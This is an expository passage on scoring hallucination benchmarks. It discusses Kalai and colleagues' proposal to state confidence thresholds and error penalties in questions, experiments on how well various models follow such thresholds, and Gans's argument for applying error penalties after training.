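In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks to see how many let models guess without penalty. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, for example, a model gets the same score for a repair that doesn't work as for admitting that it can't find the fault.

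The exception is WildBench, which is also the closest to ordinary long-form use. A language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" seems to fit the lower description. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the grading instructions, not from measured scores, but if they are right, the price of an error on WildBench can be negative, meaning that a flawed reply scores higher than an abstention. If an abstention gets 4 points and a flawed reply gets 6, the flawed reply earns a third of the points between an abstention and a perfect 10.

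The table compares this reading of WildBench with three other scoring methods. TruthRL and the factual test AA-Omniscience both use one of these three.

| Scoring | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer when confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| WildBench, if "I don't know" gets 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | any level |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 0.75 points for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 75% |

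HealthBench's rubrics give each listed fault its own negative weight. A false statement that no criterion covers loses no points, so this method penalizes only errors that someone anticipated.

Some exams for people have long penalised wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues point out that these exams include the penalty in their instructions, so candidates can work out when guessing is worthwhile.

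### Stating the threshold in the question

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks for language models to do the same. They expect little from additional tests of hallucination while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they would change the main ones. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only above a stated confidence, t, together with the points for a correct answer, an error and an abstention. A threshold of 50% corresponds to λ = 1, 75% to λ = 3 and 90% to λ = 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

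The 2026 version expresses the penalty for an error as a reward for abstaining, which is easier to understand. At a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives the other version's scores of 1, 0 and −3, so both versions rank models in the same order.

If a test doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, a model has to use the same policy whatever the penalty is. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 40. The table gives its expected score if it answers all 100, if it answers only the first 60, and if it knows the penalty and chooses accordingly.

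| Price of an error | Answers all 100 | Answers the surer 60 | Knows the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 81 | 57 | 81 |
| λ = 1 | 62 | 54 | 62 |
| λ = 3 | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| λ = 9 | −90 | 30 | 30 |

Neither fixed policy is best for every error penalty, but a model that adapts to the stated penalty can be. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test it by comparing the model's correct answers and errors at several confidence thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

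Stating the penalty in the question also makes agreement on its size less important. Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the question, the application and the users, and developers would be unlikely to agree on it. A test that states its penalty is fair even when the number is arbitrary. A company that deploys the model could put the threshold in its standing instructions, so a pharmacy and a games studio could use the same model with different penalties for errors.

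For a long answer, the instruction would also have to specify whether the threshold applies to each claim or to the whole answer. If a biography contains twenty independent claims that are each 97% likely to be true, every claim passes a 75% threshold, but the chance that all twenty are true is only 54%.

### How well models follow a stated threshold

The tests of this remedy all use short questions, and the models followed the threshold only partly. Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 75% and 90% all four scored below zero, because the share of their answers that were right was lower than the threshold. Each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

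As a simple check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. With no stated threshold, the check reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When a threshold was stated, the check raised every model's score at every error penalty. For a penalty of zero, however, Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

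Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked whether smaller open models respond to the threshold itself or only to the suggestion that they may abstain. The main tests used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts had an extra line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the share of questions on which the models abstained, and it includes two larger models that Moon tested separately.

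| Model | Extra line | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | no | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 versions | yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | no | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed the rate, and without the extra line the 12 versions abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%. An evaluator who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that the models were following a strict rule.

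Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule and has fixed beliefs will never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%. The result depends partly on what counts as abstaining. When Moon counted only abstentions declared in the first sentence, the rate was at most 2.3% for three of the four models, but 32% to 54% for the versions of the fourth, OLMo 3.

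The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain these results. In a further test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether it would give that answer. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, yet their abstention rates in the table barely rise with the threshold. These two models could at least roughly apply a stated probability, but didn't do the same with their own uncertainty.

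Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a clearer response in larger models. They first measured four models' confidence in their answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. They then told the models to rate their own confidence silently and abstain if it was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. These instructions and the multiple-choice format may partly explain why the models responded more than Moon's did.

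Kumaran and colleagues used the results to calculate how many points the threshold must rise to offset a one-point rise in confidence. The value should be 1 if a model's confidence is accurate and the model compares it directly with the threshold. DeepSeek came close, with 1.05. Gemma 3 27B underweighted its confidence (0.66), while Qwen 80B (1.49) and GPT-4o (1.80) overweighted theirs.

GPT-4o also had a strong general tendency to abstain. In the fitted model, it is equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold is about 98 points below 1.8 times its confidence. At 80% confidence, that threshold is 46%. If GPT-4o is told to answer when it is more than 60% confident, it will therefore usually abstain on questions where it is 80% confident, although it should answer them. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

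The figure for Gemma depends on the choice of prompt. With the wording that worked for the other three models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. They also strengthened or weakened a pattern in Gemma's internal activity associated with high confidence. Abstention fell to 7.0% with the strongest boost and rose to 66.5% with the strongest suppression. Gemma's confidence therefore influences whether it abstains, but it does not reliably apply the threshold in the prompt.

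Training can help, though the evidence is thin. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on questions labelled with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered 17% of questions, when it should have answered more than the 31% it answered at 50%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But this version, which Moon trained only once, answered 93% of questions when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

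### Leaving the price until later

A developer can also train a model to estimate probabilities, then apply the penalty for errors after training. Gans (2026) proves in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that, under certain conditions, this is at least as good as building the penalty into training, whatever the penalty turns out to be. The main theorem concerns yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a single claim is true.

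The proof depends on how spread out a model's probabilities are. Suppose half the claims are true. A sharp model gives half of the claims a probability of 90% and the rest 10%, while a blurred model gives 60% and 40%. Both models are calibrated. The table shows the average score per claim if a program keeps only the claims worth making.

| Price of an error | Sharp model | Blurred model |
|---|---|---|
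| λ = 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| λ = 4 | 0.25 | 0 |

The sharp model does better at all three error penalties, and no worse at any other. Gans shows that the same holds for any decision that maximises expected utility, as long as the blurred probabilities are averages of the sharp ones.

Building the price of an error into training can cause this blurring. Gans assumes that sharper predictions are harder to learn and that the training objective rewards sharpness less when it includes the price. Under these assumptions, a model trained with the price is no sharper than one trained without it. In an extreme case, training pulls a group of claims above the threshold and a group below it towards the same score, so a later user with a different price can no longer tell the two groups apart.

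These assumptions don't always hold. Gans finds that, for one common way of weighting the two kinds of error, the second assumption holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. Otherwise, including the price could make the model sharper. The theorem also assumes that one of the two trained models is a blurred version of the other, but in practice each might be sharper on different claims.

Gans extends the argument to RLHF. Training a model towards one fixed balance of aims improves it if that balance is stable and matches what users want, but makes it less adaptable if users differ or their aims change.

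Damani and colleagues' confidence training follows this approach for short answers, but it needs accurate probabilities. Moon tested a simple version without retraining. Each model judged whether its own answer was correct. A program then used labelled examples to convert this judgement into a probability, and withheld the answer if it was below the threshold.

This made the models answer less often as the threshold rose, from 46% of questions at a 50% threshold to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The program scored clearly higher than the line at the 50% threshold, but the two did not clearly differ at 75%.

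Those labelled examples came from the same question set as the test. When Moon took them from TriviaQA, a general trivia set, and applied the program to PopQA, which covers subjects from famous to obscure, the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored lower than it would have by abstaining on all of them. A program adjusted using questions about presidents could have the same problem with questions about botanists.

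Another option is to train one model that takes the price as an input. Moon cites an experiment in which such a model responded only weakly to the price. In the same experiment, models each trained for a single price did better than an external threshold when the price was high, so setting the price after training is not always best.

A developer can also blend separately trained models using Xiong and Singh's method, since the net claim score is a weighted sum. In theory, an equal blend of models trained at λ = 1 and λ = 9 should behave like a model trained at λ = 5, with a threshold of 83%. This assumes that both models started from the same point, had the same KL penalty and each reached the best policy for its λ. If the λ = 9 model had stopped answering, the blend would hardly answer either. The developer would also have to run both models for every answer.

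Someone still has to choose the penalty for an error and apply it. Gans finds that building preferences into training can be better when people struggle to use probabilities, because the model then handles the probabilities for them. A hospital can set a program to withhold any statement about dosage that is less than 99% certain. But someone who just wants to know who Maria Claes was is unlikely to weigh twenty separate probabilities, so the developer has to choose the penalty on that reader's behalf.
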